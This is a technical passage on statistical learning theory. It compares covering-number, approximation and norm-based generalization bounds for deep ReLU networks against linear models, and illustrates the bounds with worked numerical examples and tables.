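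Both entropies contain the same term n ln(1/ε), which dominates as ε shrinks. But by the formula in the table, ε would have to be about 10⁻¹⁸⁸ or smaller for the entropy of the depth-100 network to be at most twice that of the linear model. Nagler's version of the result holds when 1/ε is at most polynomial in W and L, which covers any accuracy of practical interest.

### How fast the depth may grow

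At fixed ε and B = 1, the ratio of the two entropies is about L ln W / ln n, up to constants. Its behaviour as n grows depends on how L changes with n.

For fixed depth L, ln n is about 2 ln W when W is large, so the ratio approaches L/2. A network of depth 4 has about twice the entropy of a linear model with the same number of parameters and weight limit, however wide it becomes. The claim is therefore correct for fixed depth, up to a constant factor. When the linear model has limited outputs, the ratio also grows like ln n.

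If the depth L is ln n, the ratio grows like half of ln n. It is 5 at a million parameters and 11 at a trillion, where the depth is 28. The claim is therefore correct up to a logarithm, which is how Guo and colleagues state it, but the deep network would still need 5 or 11 times as many examples as the linear model for the same bound.

If the width stays fixed, the depth is proportional to n and the entropy grows like n². Doubling the depth of the width-10 network to 20,000 raises the ratio from about 1,490 to about 2,850. The claim is false in this case, and the lower bound of Ou and Bölcskei proves this for any fixed width of at least 60.

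These three cases assume that weights are real numbers. *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks (2026)* notes that an entropy of n ln(1/ε) for a model with n parameters is only a heuristic. Without bounded ranges, finite precision or some regularity in how the function depends on the parameters, the parameter count does not limit how much information the model can hold.

The claim holds at any depth if the weights have finite precision. With 32-bit weights and a fixed architecture, the earlier limit of 32n bits applies, so every table entry greater than 32 drops to 32. That is about 1.5 times the 20.8 bits per coefficient that the linear model with real weights between −1 and 1 requires. The linear model whose outputs stay between −1 and 1 requires at least 3.3 bits, so 32 is at most ten times as large.

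## What depth gains when the covering numbers are equal

Covering numbers limit how far a trained model's test error can exceed its training error. The lowest achievable training error depends on whether the class contains a good approximation to the function behind the data. Two classes with equal covering numbers can therefore have very different test errors.

### Approximation error and entropy

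In regression, each label is a noisy value of an unknown target function g, so y = g(x) + σξ, where ξ is standard normal and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With squared loss, the test error of a function f is σ² plus the average of (f(x) − g(x))². No method can remove σ², so statisticians study the second term, called the prediction error.

Suppose training finds the function in a class F that fits the m examples best. Ou and Bölcskei combine earlier results into the bound

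expected prediction error ≤ C ( ε² + (ln N(ε², F) + 1) / m ),

where ε is the root-mean-square distance from g to the nearest function in F. The covering number uses the largest difference over all inputs, and C depends on the noise and on the largest outputs. The first term is the approximation error, and the second is the price of choosing from a large class.

The bound here has the entropy divided by m, whereas the uniform convergence bounds had the square root of that ratio. The difference arises because a function close to g has almost the same loss as g on every example. If the average of (f − g)² is D, the difference between their training errors is about D, with a random error of order √(D/m). The union bound over the cover raises that random error to √(D ln N/m), so noise can make f look better than g only if D is at most of order ln N/m.

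### Smooth targets

A Lipschitz function's output changes by no more than its input does. The Lipschitz functions on the interval from 0 to 1, with values between −1 and 1, have a metric entropy of order 1/ε, because such a function can go up or down on each of about 1/ε short pieces independently of the others. For functions of d inputs with r bounded derivatives, the entropy is of order (1/ε)^(d/r).

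This limits every method of approximation. Suppose every target in a set G is within κ of some function in a class F. Each target is then within 2κ of some centre of a κ-cover of F. Moving the centres into G at most doubles that distance, so N(κ, F) is at least N(4κ, G). A class with entropy H therefore cannot approximate all of these smooth functions with error much smaller than H^(−r/d), whatever its architecture.

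Guo and colleagues use their covering bound in an argument of this kind. They prove that for some smooth target, every network with n parameters has an error of at least a constant times

[ L² n ln n ln(BW) ]^(−r/d).

Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, cite the classical result that polynomials with n coefficients reach an error of order n^(−r/d). So a network whose depth is at most ln n and whose weights are at most polynomial in n can improve on a linear model only by logarithmic factors. Guo and colleagues compare deep networks with one-hidden-layer networks, but this polynomial result extends their conclusion to linear models. Replacing their cover with the rounding cover changes L² to L.

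Much deeper networks are more accurate per parameter, but their entropy is also larger. For Lipschitz functions of one input and networks of width W and depth L with weights between −1 and 1, Ou and Bölcskei show that the best possible error is of order 1/(W²L² ln W). With n ≈ W²L parameters, this is about 1/(nL ln W), so the network's error is smaller than that of a linear model with n coefficients by a factor of about L ln W. The network's entropy is larger by about the same factor.

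Ou and Bölcskei then balance the two terms of the regression bound by keeping the width fixed and letting the depth L grow like m^(1/6). The approximation error ε is of order 1/L² = m^(−1/3) and the entropy is of order L² = m^(1/3), so ε² and entropy/m are both of order m^(−2/3).

No method has a faster rate on these targets. By a theorem of Yang and Barron, the best possible prediction error is of order κ², where κ solves κ² = ln M(κ, G)/m and M(κ, G) is the packing number of the set G of targets. For Lipschitz functions, ln M(κ, G) is of order 1/κ, so the best possible error is of order m^(−2/3).

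The best earlier bound for deep fully connected networks had an extra factor of (ln m)⁶, which is about 7 million at a million examples. Ignoring constants, the earlier bound is then about 700 for functions whose values lie between −1 and 1, and it falls below 1 only when m reaches about 25 trillion. The earlier theorem covers a wider range of smooth functions, but it relies on networks with arbitrarily large weights, so its proof uses the VC-dimension. Ou and Bölcskei could use covering numbers because their networks need no weight larger than 1.

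A simple linear model has the same rate. With a million examples, it can divide the interval into 100 equal bins of about 10,000 examples each and predict the average label in each bin. The target varies by at most 0.01 within a bin, which contributes at most 0.0001 to the squared error, and the noise contributes σ²/10,000. In general, with m examples, m^(1/3) bins give an error of order m^(−2/3).

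### One step function

Now let the target be a step, equal to 0 below an unknown threshold t and 1 from t onwards. Two ReLU units can imitate it with the ramp

ρ((x − t)/h) − ρ((x − t)/h − 1),

which climbs from 0 to 1 between t and t + h. Its average squared difference from the step is h/3. With h = 0.001 the weights are about a thousand and the error is 0.00033. The network has seven parameters, and training can move the ramp to wherever the data puts the jump.

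A linear model fixes its features before seeing any labels, so it must use the same features for every threshold. If the threshold t is uniformly distributed over the interval, the average product of a step's values at x and x′ is min(x, x′). By the theory of principal components, the best n features leave an average squared error equal to the sum of all but the n largest eigenvalues of this function. The eigenvalues are 1/((k − ½)²π²) for k = 1, 2, 3, …, so the error is about 1/(π²n). Reducing the error to 0.00033 takes about 300 features.

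We can also compare the two classes at equal entropy. At ε = 0.1, the rounding cover for the two-unit network takes about 203 bits. A linear class with outputs between −1 and 1 needs at least 3.3 bits per coefficient, so with the same entropy it has at most 61 coefficients and an average error of at least 0.0017, five times the network's. If the ramp is a thousand times steeper, the network's cover grows only to about 343 bits, while a linear class with that entropy has an error about 3,000 times the network's.

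Noise adds about σ²/m to the linear model's error for every coefficient. The total error, 1/(π²n) + σ²n/m, is smallest when n = √m/(πσ), where it equals 2σ/(π√m). For σ = 1 and 10,000 examples, this is about 0.006 with 32 features. A method that looks for the threshold directly typically misplaces it by only a few examples, because misplacing it by k examples requires the noise on those examples to add up to more than k/2. Its squared error is a few ten-thousandths and shrinks like 1/m.

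### Why averaging hurts linear estimators

Adding features to the linear model does not help. Hayakawa and Suzuki (2019), in *On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning*, consider all linear estimators, whose predictions have the form Σ yᵢφᵢ(x), where the functions φᵢ can depend on the training inputs but not on the labels. These include least squares with fixed features and kernel ridge regression, which can use infinitely many features.

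A linear estimator's worst-case error over a class of functions equals its worst-case error over the convex hull of the class, which is the set of all weighted averages of its functions. If h is the average of two targets f and g, then with the same inputs and noise, the estimator's output on data from h is the average of its outputs on data from f and g. Its error at h is therefore the average of its errors at f and g, so its squared error at h is at most the average of its squared errors at f and g. The same argument applies to any weighted average of functions in the class.

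For steps, the hull is much larger than the class. Fifty step functions cover all the others to within a root-mean-square distance of 0.1, and the entropy of the class grows only like ln(1/ε). But averages of steps come arbitrarily close to every increasing function that runs from 0 to 1, and the entropy of the class of these functions grows like 1/ε. A linear estimator that learns steps well must also learn all of these functions well.

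Hayakawa and Suzuki show that the hull of the piecewise constant functions with at most k jumps and limited total height contains every function of limited total variation, meaning its rises and falls add up to at most a fixed amount. When the target is one of these piecewise constant functions, the error of linear estimators shrinks no faster than m^(−1/2), while deep networks reach 1/m up to logarithmic factors, which is nearly the best possible rate.

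Hayakawa and Suzuki also study targets built from a few localised patterns with quickly shrinking coefficients. For some of these classes, linear estimators can converge arbitrarily slowly even though the order of the entropy stays the same. The paper has no matching guarantee for deep networks in that range, but the result shows that the entropy of the targets alone does not determine how well a linear method learns them.

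*Adaptivity of deep ReLU network for learning* (2018) shows that linear estimators are also suboptimal for some continuous functions whose smoothness varies from place to place. It attributes this to the non-convexity of the set of target functions, not to roughness.

### How much of the gain is due to depth

The network that imitates a step has only one hidden layer. *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar result for functions of one input whose slope has limited total variation. A shallow network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reaches the best possible rate of m^(−4/5) if training finds a global minimum, while the best linear estimators reach only m^(−3/4). Some older nonlinear methods, such as locally adaptive splines and wavelet shrinkage, match the network's rate.

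The table shows the best rates for three kinds of target function with one input. The last two columns give the number of examples needed for a prediction error of 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Target functions | Networks | Linear estimators | Examples, network | Examples, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | m^(−2/3) | m^(−2/3) | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Slope of limited variation | m^(−4/5) | m^(−3/4) | 5,600 | 10,000 |
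| Piecewise constant | about 1/m | m^(−1/2) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

In these cases the network gains because its features are learned from the data. Depth matters when there are two or more inputs. In the plane, the output of a ReLU unit has a crease along an entire straight line. A network with one hidden layer adds up such units, so its creases cross the whole plane, and it cannot be nonzero only inside a small square.

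A second hidden layer makes this possible. For each of the two coordinates, four first-layer units form a trapezoid that is 1 along the square's side and 0 a little beyond it. A second-layer unit adds the two trapezoids, subtracts 1 and applies ρ. The result is 1 inside the square and 0 wherever either trapezoid is 0.

*Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks* (2017) studies functions whose smooth pieces, and the curved boundaries between them, have β derivatives. Getting the best accuracy for a given number of weights requires a depth of at least a constant times β/d. This minimum does not depend on the accuracy, so the additional depth multiplies the entropy by at most a fixed factor, apart from logarithms.

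*Deep Neural Networks Learn Non-Smooth Functions Effectively* (2018) extends the comparison to learning from noisy data. It proves that deep networks reach the optimal rate for piecewise smooth functions and that linear estimators do not, but it does not claim that every other method fails to reach that rate.

These theorems are about the function in the class that fits the data best. Ou and Bölcskei allow training to miss the best fit by a small margin, but none of the results shows that the usual training algorithms get that close.

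### The beer game

Lin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Q-learning, a method for learning to make sequences of decisions. A Q-function gives the total future reward for taking an action in a given situation and acting optimally afterwards. They estimate it by solving one regression problem for each stage of the task, starting from the last. Rewards are often piecewise constant. For example, a robot that picks up objects may get a reward of 1 if it ends up holding one and 0 otherwise, and the Q-function then has jumps too.

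They prove that a network with two hidden layers and on the order of N^d parameters can approximate any function that is constant on each of N^d equal cubes, to any accuracy. They conclude that deep networks outperform linear models of the same size. The theorem does not establish this for every linear model, because the cubes are fixed in advance. A linear model with one feature per cube, equal to 1 inside it and 0 elsewhere, represents all of these functions exactly with N^d coefficients. The network does have an advantage when the locations of the jumps are unknown, or when only a few unknown cubes have nonzero values.

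Lin and colleagues also test depth in the beer game, a supply chain exercise in which players order stock without knowing future demand and pay for both surpluses and shortages. They report that deep Q-learning improves on shallow Q-learning when the reward is suitable and there is plenty of data, but hardly does so when the reward is badly specified or the data set is small.

The experiment compares the performance of trained networks, which depends on approximation error, estimation error and the difficulty of training. A difference between deep and shallow networks could come from any of these, so the experiment does not measure capacity.

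The theory does not predict the best depth. The bound of Lin and colleagues multiplies errors at later stages by powers of 3μ, where 1/μ is the probability of the least likely available action in the training data. With four equally likely actions and ten stages, the largest multiplier is 12⁹, or about 5 billion.

### Counting bits instead of parameters

The curse of dimensionality is the rapid increase in the number of parameters needed to approximate a function as the number of inputs grows. To approximate Lipschitz functions of d inputs to an error of 0.1, a polynomial needs on the order of 10^d coefficients, which is ten billion for ten inputs. Several theorems appear to show that neural networks escape this. Mao and Xu argue that the comparison should count bits rather than parameters, because a computer has to store every parameter with finite precision. Metric entropy is the number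 of bits needed to specify a function to a given accuracy.

Like the Maiorov–Pinkus networks described earlier, the formula θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos(⌊θ₃x⌋)), where ⌊·⌋ rounds down to a whole number, can approximate any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 as closely as we like with three parameters. The parameter θ₃ cuts the interval into short pieces, and a suitable θ₂, usually enormous, sets the value on all of them at once, with the information about the function stored in its digits.

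Deep ReLU networks show a milder version of this effect. With constant width and depth proportional to n, they approximate functions of d inputs with r derivatives to an error of order n^(−2r/d). This halves the exponent in the number of parameters needed for a given error. With ten inputs, it can reduce that number from ten billion to a hundred thousand.

But the construction that Mao and Xu analyse allows weights as large as 2^(Cn) for some constant C. By the rounding argument, each weight then needs on the order of n² bits, and the whole network needs on the order of n³ bits. With N_b bits in total, the network's error is of order N_b^(−2r/(3d)). Polynomials reach N_b^(−r/d) up to a logarithmic factor, and the entropy of the targets rules out a faster rate. In the example with ten inputs, the network uses on the order of 10¹⁵ bits, and the polynomial uses about 10¹⁰ times a logarithmic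 factor.

Mao and Xu note that the weight limit may be larger than necessary and that a better construction could improve the network's rate. Ou and Bölcskei give such a construction for Lipschitz functions of one input. Their weights stay between −1 and 1, so each needs only about L ln W bits, and the network needs on the order of W²L² ln W bits in total. The error is one over that number, up to a constant, which is the best possible rate. Deep networks therefore need not be worse than polynomials with the same number of bits, but they use fewer parameters only by storing more bits in each one.

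Mao and Xu instead attribute dimension-free rates to the small size of the target class. Shallow ReLU networks with n units approximate the functions in a Barron space, which are weighted averages of ReLU units, to an error of order n^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)), where d is the number of inputs. This rate is never slower than n^(−1/2) for any d, and the entropy of the target class gives the same exponent. The class is about as small as a class of functions with (d + 3)/2 derivatives, or 6.5 for ten inputs. On that smoother class, a linear model with fixed ReLU features has the same rate.

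Mao and Xu conclude that no method fundamentally exceeds the classical rates once precision is counted. The entropy of the targets sets the same limit for every method, but linear models can fall far short of it. The seven-parameter network needs about 400 bits to store a step function with an average squared error of one millionth, even with every weight rounded as finely as in the rounding cover, while a linear model needs about 100,000 coefficients for the same error.

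## Bounds that depend on the size of the weights

The class of linear models whose weight vectors have length at most R has Rademacher complexity at most RX/√m on m inputs of length at most X, however many coefficients the models have. The entropy bounds for deep networks grow with the number of parameters. Researchers have therefore looked for a bound like RX/√m for deep networks, with norms of the weight matrices in place of R. The bounds they have found contain the product of all the layers' norms, and most also contain a factor that grows with depth.

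The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and is never smaller than the spectral norm. The two are equal if the matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. For higher ranks, the Frobenius norm can be much larger. For example, the 50 × 50 identity matrix has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm about 7.1.

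The networks in this section have no biases, so they compute A_L ρ(A_{L−1} ρ( … ρ(A₁x))). A network with biases fits this form if we add an input equal to 1 and a unit in each hidden layer that passes it on, although this can increase the norms of the weight matrices.

### Covering what a layer computes

The rounding cover approximates the weights, so its size depends on the number of weights. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett and colleagues instead cover the outputs that the weights produce on the m training inputs.

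We assume that the inputs to one layer have root-mean-square length at most Z on the sample, and that the lengths of its units' weight vectors sum to at most b. The layer's output on the sample is a weighted sum of pieces, each of which copies one input coordinate into one unit and leaves the other units at zero. If we multiply each weight's absolute value by the root-mean-square size of its input coordinate, the products sum to at most bZ, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to each unit.

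Maurey's sampling argument, which approximates a weighted sum by an average of randomly chosen pieces, now works as it did for a single weight vector. The average of some k pieces, suitably scaled, lies within bZ/√k of the layer's output. A layer with at most W inputs and W units has at most 2W² pieces, counting signs, so

ln N(ε) ≤ ⌈b²Z²/ε²⌉ ln(2W²),

where distance is the root-mean-square length of the difference between two outputs on the sample.

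The width appears explicitly only in the logarithm, but b can also depend on it. For the 50 × 50 identity matrix, b is 50. If Bartlett and colleagues had limited the Frobenius norm instead, their entropy bound would have gained a factor of W, because the sum of the units' lengths can be √W times as large as the Frobenius norm.

### Carrying the cover through the network

Let s_ℓ be the limit on the spectral norm of layer ℓ and b_ℓ the limit on the sum of the lengths of its units' weight vectors. We first cover the outputs of layer 1 to accuracy ε₁. For each centre of this cover, we apply ρ and cover the possible outputs of layer 2 to accuracy ε₂, and we continue in this way to the last layer. The total number of centres is at most the product of the bounds for each layer, so the entropy of the network is at most the sum of the layers' entropy bounds.

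If D_ℓ is the distance between a network's output after layer ℓ and the centre that approximates it, then

D_ℓ ≤ s_ℓ D_{ℓ−1} + ε_ℓ,

because ρ cannot increase a distance and the layer stretches it by at most s_ℓ. An error made at layer ℓ therefore reaches the output multiplied by at most s_{ℓ+1}⋯s_L. By the same reasoning, the inputs to layer ℓ have length at most X s₁⋯s_{ℓ−1}.

Write Λ for the product s₁⋯s_L and let layer ℓ cause a share α_ℓ of the total error ε. Ignoring the rounding up, its entropy is at most

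X²Λ² (b_ℓ/s_ℓ)² ln(2W²) / (α_ℓ²ε²).

The sum over layers is smallest when α_ℓ is proportional to (b_ℓ/s_ℓ)^(2/3). This gives the bound of Bartlett and colleagues for the whole network:

ln N(ε, F) ≤ (X²Λ² ln(2W²) / ε²) · ( Σ_ℓ (b_ℓ/s_ℓ)^(2/3) )³.

If b_ℓ/s_ℓ has the same value q in every layer, the cubed sum equals L³q². One factor of L comes from adding the entropies of the L layers. The other two arise because each layer may contribute at most ε/L to the total error ε, and a layer's entropy grows as the inverse square of its permitted error.

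Dudley's integral then gives a Rademacher complexity of order

q L^(3/2) ΛX/√m,

times logarithms of m and W. The linear bound has the same form, with R in place of qL^(3/2)Λ. The sum of the units' lengths is at least the Frobenius norm, so q is at least 1, and at depth 100 the extra factor is at least 1,000. Since the bound shrinks like 1/√m, offsetting that factor takes a million times as many examples. Golowich and colleagues point out that even if ΛX is a constant, the bound becomes trivial once L is of order m^(1/3), which is 100 layers for a million examples.

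A student paper, Yang's *ECE543 Project Paper* (2019), disputes this, claiming to remove the factor L^(3/2) by moving the product Λ inside the sum over layers. The factor remains, because the sum has L terms, each at least Λ^(2/3), which makes the bound at least L^(3/2)Λ.

### The margin

Bartlett and colleagues use the margin to turn this into a bound on classification errors. A classifier with several classes has one output per class and picks the class with the largest output. Its margin on an example is the output for the correct class minus the largest of the other outputs, so the margin is positive when the classifier is right.

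They fix a value γ > 0 and use a loss that equals 1 when the margin is zero or negative, falls in a straight line to 0 at margin γ, and stays at 0 beyond that. This loss is at least 1 on every mistake, so its average bounds the error rate. It changes by at most 2/γ when the output vector moves by a distance of 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new data is therefore at most the fraction of training examples with margin γ or less, plus a term of order

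(ΛX / (γ√m)) · ( Σ_ℓ (b_ℓ/s_ℓ)^(2/3) )^(3/2),

times logarithms, plus a term of order √(ln(1/δ)/m).

Dividing Λ by γ removes the effect of scale. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles the outputs, the margins and Λ, but does not change the predicted classes or the ratio Λ/γ.

Bartlett and colleagues also give a version with large explicit constants. With a million examples, width 50, and X, Λ, γ and all the ratios b_ℓ/s_ℓ equal to 1, the main term is about 4.6 L^(3/2). This is about 24 at depth 3, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

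The limits on the norms need not be set before training, because Bartlett and colleagues apply the theorem to many possible limits at once and split the failure probability δ among them. They can also replace the lengths in b_ℓ with distances from any fixed reference matrix. For given inputs, adding a fixed matrix to the weights shifts the layer's outputs by the same amount whatever the weights are, so the covering number is unchanged. The layers of a residual network are often close to the identity, which makes the identity a natural reference.

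### Peeling off one layer at a time

A norm bound does not require covering numbers. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) bounds the Rademacher complexity directly by removing one layer at a time, a technique called peeling. The theorem covers a family of norms, of which the Frobenius norm is the simplest case. Let r_ℓ be the limit on the Frobenius norm of layer ℓ, and let R now be the product r₁⋯r_L.

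The last layer has a single weight vector of length at most r_L. The largest correlation it can achieve with the random signs σᵢ is r_L times the length of Σᵢ σᵢ ρ(A h(xᵢ)), where A is the previous layer's weight matrix and h(xᵢ) is that layer's input on example i.

The squared length of this sum has one term for each row of A. Since ρ(ct) = cρ(t) for positive c, each term equals the squared length of the row times a number that depends only on the row's direction. The squared lengths add up to at most r_{L−1}². The total is therefore largest when a single unit, with the best direction, gets all the weight:

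sup over A of ‖Σᵢ σᵢ ρ(A h(xᵢ))‖ = r_{L−1} · sup over ‖a‖ = 1 of |Σᵢ σᵢ ρ(a·h(xᵢ))|.

This step removes the width from the bound. It remains to remove ρ, which Neyshabur and colleagues do with the contraction lemma. Suppose φ(0) = 0 and φ never changes faster than its argument. Then for every class F,

E sup over f in F of |Σᵢ σᵢ φ(f(xᵢ))| ≤ 2 E sup over f in F of |Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ)|.

ReLU satisfies both conditions. With ρ gone, the best direction a gives the length of Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ), which has the same form as the expression we started with, one layer earlier. Each hidden layer thus contributes its norm and a factor of 2. After L − 1 hidden layers,

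Rad_S(F) ≤ 2^(L−1) RX/√m.

At depth 10 this is 512 times the linear bound.

The factor 2 comes from the absolute values, and without them the lemma holds with a factor of 1. The absolute values do not add this factor if φ(−t) = −φ(t), as for tanh, because flipping the signs of a unit's weights then flips the sign of its output, so the best match is already positive. Neyshabur and colleagues use this to avoid the factor when they limit the sum of each unit's absolute weights. The argument does not apply to ReLU, which lacks this symmetry.

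A bound's usefulness depends on the choice of norm as well as on the proof. Suppose we limit the length of each unit's weight vector instead of the layer's Frobenius norm. We can replace a unit with W copies of itself and average them in an extra layer, using W weights of 1/W. The function stays the same, but the averaging vector has length only 1/√W. With W = 100, each extra layer divides the product of the layers' largest lengths by ten. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that, under such a limit, sufficiently wide networks can fit any number of points however small the product is.

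### Peeling inside a logarithm

Golowich and colleagues reduce the factor 2^(L−1) to about √L. They use the same steps but apply them to an exponential. For any λ > 0 and any random quantity Z, Jensen's inequality gives

E[Z] ≤ (1/λ) ln E[exp(λZ)].

Let Z be the best match to the random signs, m times the quantity in the definition of Rademacher complexity. Golowich and colleagues show that one can peel layers inside the exponential, and that each peeling step multiplies the expectation by 2. After all the layers,

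m Rad_S(F) ≤ (1/λ) ln( 2^L · E exp(λR ‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖) ).

The factors of 2 are now inside the logarithm, where they add only L ln 2. The length ‖Σᵢσᵢxᵢ‖ averages at most X√m. It also stays close to its average, since flipping one sign changes it by at most 2X. As a result, the right-hand side is at most

RX√m + (L ln 2)/λ + λR²X²m/2.

A large λ makes the second term small and the third large. The best choice is λ = √(2L ln 2)/(RX√m), and it yields

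Rad_S(F) ≤ (1 + √(2L ln 2)) RX/√m.

The factor in front of the linear bound is 4.7 at depth 10 and 12.8 at depth 100. Roughly speaking, each peeling step chooses between two signs, so the proof must bound the largest of 2^L random quantities. Each is close to its average, and by the same reasoning as in Massart's lemma, the largest of K such quantities exceeds the average by an amount proportional to √(ln K), which is proportional to √L when K = 2^L.

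The method works for other norms too. Limit the sum of the absolute weights into each unit to some value in each layer, let R₁ be the product of these limits, and suppose that no input coordinate exceeds X_∞ in absolute value. Golowich and colleagues prove a bound of

2 R₁X_∞ √( (L + 1 + ln d) / m )

for d inputs. The linear bound for this norm already contains √(2 ln(2d)). With 100,000 inputs, the bound for the network is therefore only 1.9 times the linear one at depth 10, and 4.3 times at depth 100. Nearly a decade later, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) uses a bound of this form as its norm-based tool. It notes that the bound stays the same however wide the network is, while bounds based on network size grow like WL/√m. A limit on the path norm, which adds up the weight products along all routes through the network, also costs at most about √L when the norms are at most 1, as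 Nakhleh and Nowak show.

Neither type of norm is always better, and Yang gives an example favouring each. If all W units in a layer copy the same single input, each unit's weights have an absolute sum of 1, but the layer's Frobenius norm is √W. If one unit has W weights of 1/√W and the other units' weights are all zero, the Frobenius norm is 1 and that unit's absolute sum is √W. At width 100, using the wrong norm makes the bound larger by a factor of 10 per layer.

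### Removing the depth factor

Golowich and colleagues also prove a bound with no explicit dependence on depth. They start with a network that has diagonal weight matrices and no activation function, so it multiplies the diagonals together entry by entry. If every diagonal has two entries of 1/√2, each layer has Frobenius norm 1, but the product has entries of 0.03 after 10 layers and 10⁻¹⁵ after 100. The output stays large only if nearly every diagonal is close to having a single nonzero entry, which makes the matrix close to rank one.

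The same holds in general. Let Γ be the smallest product of spectral norms that the class allows. The ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm is at least 1 in every layer, and the product of these ratios is at most R/Γ, so one of the first r layers has a ratio of at most (R/Γ)^(1/r). If R/Γ = 10 and r = 100, that layer's ratio is at most about 1.023, and replacing its matrix with the nearest rank-one matrix changes the output by at most 22% of ΛX. With r = 10,000, the change is at most about 2%.

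A rank-one layer passes on only one number, so the network splits into two parts. The part before it has depth at most r and a single output. The part after it is a function of one variable, and the spectral norms limit its slope. Such one-variable functions have entropy of order 1/ε, like the Lipschitz functions described earlier, and including them increases the bound by only a constant factor and logarithms of m.

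The complexity is then of order √(r/m) for the shallower part, plus √(ln(R/Γ)/r) for the replacement error. Choosing r of order √m balances the two. The final bound is of order

RX · min{ (ln m)^(3/4) √(ln(R/Γ)) / m^(1/4), √(L/m) },

where ln(R/Γ) counts as 1 if it is smaller.

The depth-free expression shrinks more slowly as m grows, so it is smaller than the depth-dependent one only if L exceeds √m (ln m)^(3/2) ln(R/Γ). Ignoring constants, that means at least 2,800 layers for 10,000 examples and 51,000 for a million.

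The bound is also independent of depth only if R/Γ stays bounded as the network gets deeper. If each layer's Frobenius norm exceeds its spectral norm by 1%, ln(R/Γ) is about 0.01L, so the bound depends on depth again.

Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, removes the factor √L in many cases without the slower rate. The best match to the random signs averages at most about R/√m times a depth factor, where R is the product of Frobenius norms. Flipping one sign, however, changes it by an amount that depends only on the largest possible output, and therefore on the spectral norms. After several layers, the match can be much closer to its average than the proof of Golowich and colleagues assumes. Sellke peels the layers in blocks and uses the tighter estimate at the end of each block. If R(d) is the product of the ratios of spectral to Frobenius limits in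 the first d layers, with R(0) = 1, the result is

Rad_S(F) ≤ 15 (RX/√m) √( R(0) + R(1) + … + R(L−1) ).

If the ratio is 0.9 in every layer, the sum is at most 10 at any depth. If the ratio is 1, the sum is L and the √L remains.

This refinement does not make the bound small for matrices of high rank. For 50 × 50 identity layers the ratio is 0.14, and Sellke's method, with one layer per block, gives a factor of about 5.8 at any depth. But R grows by a factor of 7.1 per layer while the spectral norms stay at 1. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) likewise notes that most earlier size-independent bounds depend on norms of all the layers that can be arbitrarily larger than the spectral norms.

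Some newer bounds limit the rank as well as the norm. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) describes one that has no logarithmic factors in its complexity estimate but contains a constant raised to the power of the depth. The researchers who proved it conjecture that a more careful analysis would remove that constant.

Spectral norms alone also give a depth-free bound. A network's output changes at most Λ times as fast as its input, so the networks are a subset of all functions with this property. Golowich and colleagues use this to derive a bound of order ΛX/m^(1/d) for d inputs. With ten inputs, halving the bound takes 1,024 times as many examples.

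### A deep linear network

A network without activation functions shows how much of the depth factors the proofs themselves introduce. If we remove every ρ, the network computes

x ↦ A_L A_{L−1} ⋯ A₁ x,

a linear function whose weight vector w is the product of the matrices. Each matrix lengthens a vector by at most its spectral norm, which is at most its Frobenius norm, so w has length at most R.

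Every such w is also possible, because the first layer can have one active unit with weight vector (r₁/R)w and each later layer can have a single nonzero weight r_ℓ. These weights satisfy the norm limits, and their product is w. The class is therefore exactly the linear class with weight limit R, at every depth and width. If all inputs have length X, its Rademacher complexity is between 0.71 and 1 times RX/√m.

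The theorems above still apply, since the identity function satisfies every condition they place on the activation. They add the depth factors 2^(L−1), 1 + √(2L ln 2) and L^(3/2), but the bound for this network holds without these factors, so they come entirely from the proofs.

The peeling proof can be repaired for linear networks, because with no ρ to remove it does not need the contraction lemma, and each layer contributes only its norm to the bound. The spectral cover cannot be repaired this way, because it has to divide the permitted error among the layers even when they are linear.

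Golowich and colleagues use a similar test case, a ReLU network with a single unit in each layer. If its later weights are positive, it computes a multiple of ρ(w·x), and its complexity is also at most RX/√m at any depth. Every matrix in this network has rank one, so Sellke's bound keeps the factor √L even though the true complexity does not grow with depth.

The table shows each bound as a multiple of X/√m. All layers have the same norm. Within each layer, the spectral norm, Frobenius norm and sum of unit lengths are equal, as they are for rank-one matrices with one active unit. The column for the spectral cover omits logarithms and constants.

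| Norm per layer | Depth L | Deep linear network | Peeling in a logarithm | Spectral cover | Peeling, factor 2 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 1.6 | 11 | 179 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.000027 | 0.00034 | 0.027 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 4.7 | 32 | 512 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 12.8 | 1,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁹ |
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 4,840 | 32,400 | 524,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 × 10³¹ | 1.3 × 10³³ | 8.0 × 10⁵⁹ |

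The product of the layer norms affects the bounds far more than whether the depth factor is √L or L^(3/2). At depth 100, raising each layer's norm from 1 to 2 multiplies every bound by about 10³⁰.

The tiny values for norm 0.9 at depth 100 are less useful than they look, because the network's outputs are at most 0.000027X and its margins are just as small. In a problem with two classes, the margin is the output multiplied by the sign of the correct label, so γ cannot usefully exceed ΛX. After division by γ, the bound from peeling in a logarithm is therefore at least 12.8/√m at depth 100, whatever the norms are.

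Layer norms above 1 weaken the bound when the margins don't grow along with the product of the norms. If the layers have norm 2, X = 1 and the margins on the training data are about 1, the depth-10 network needs more than 20 million examples to bring 4,840/√m below 1.

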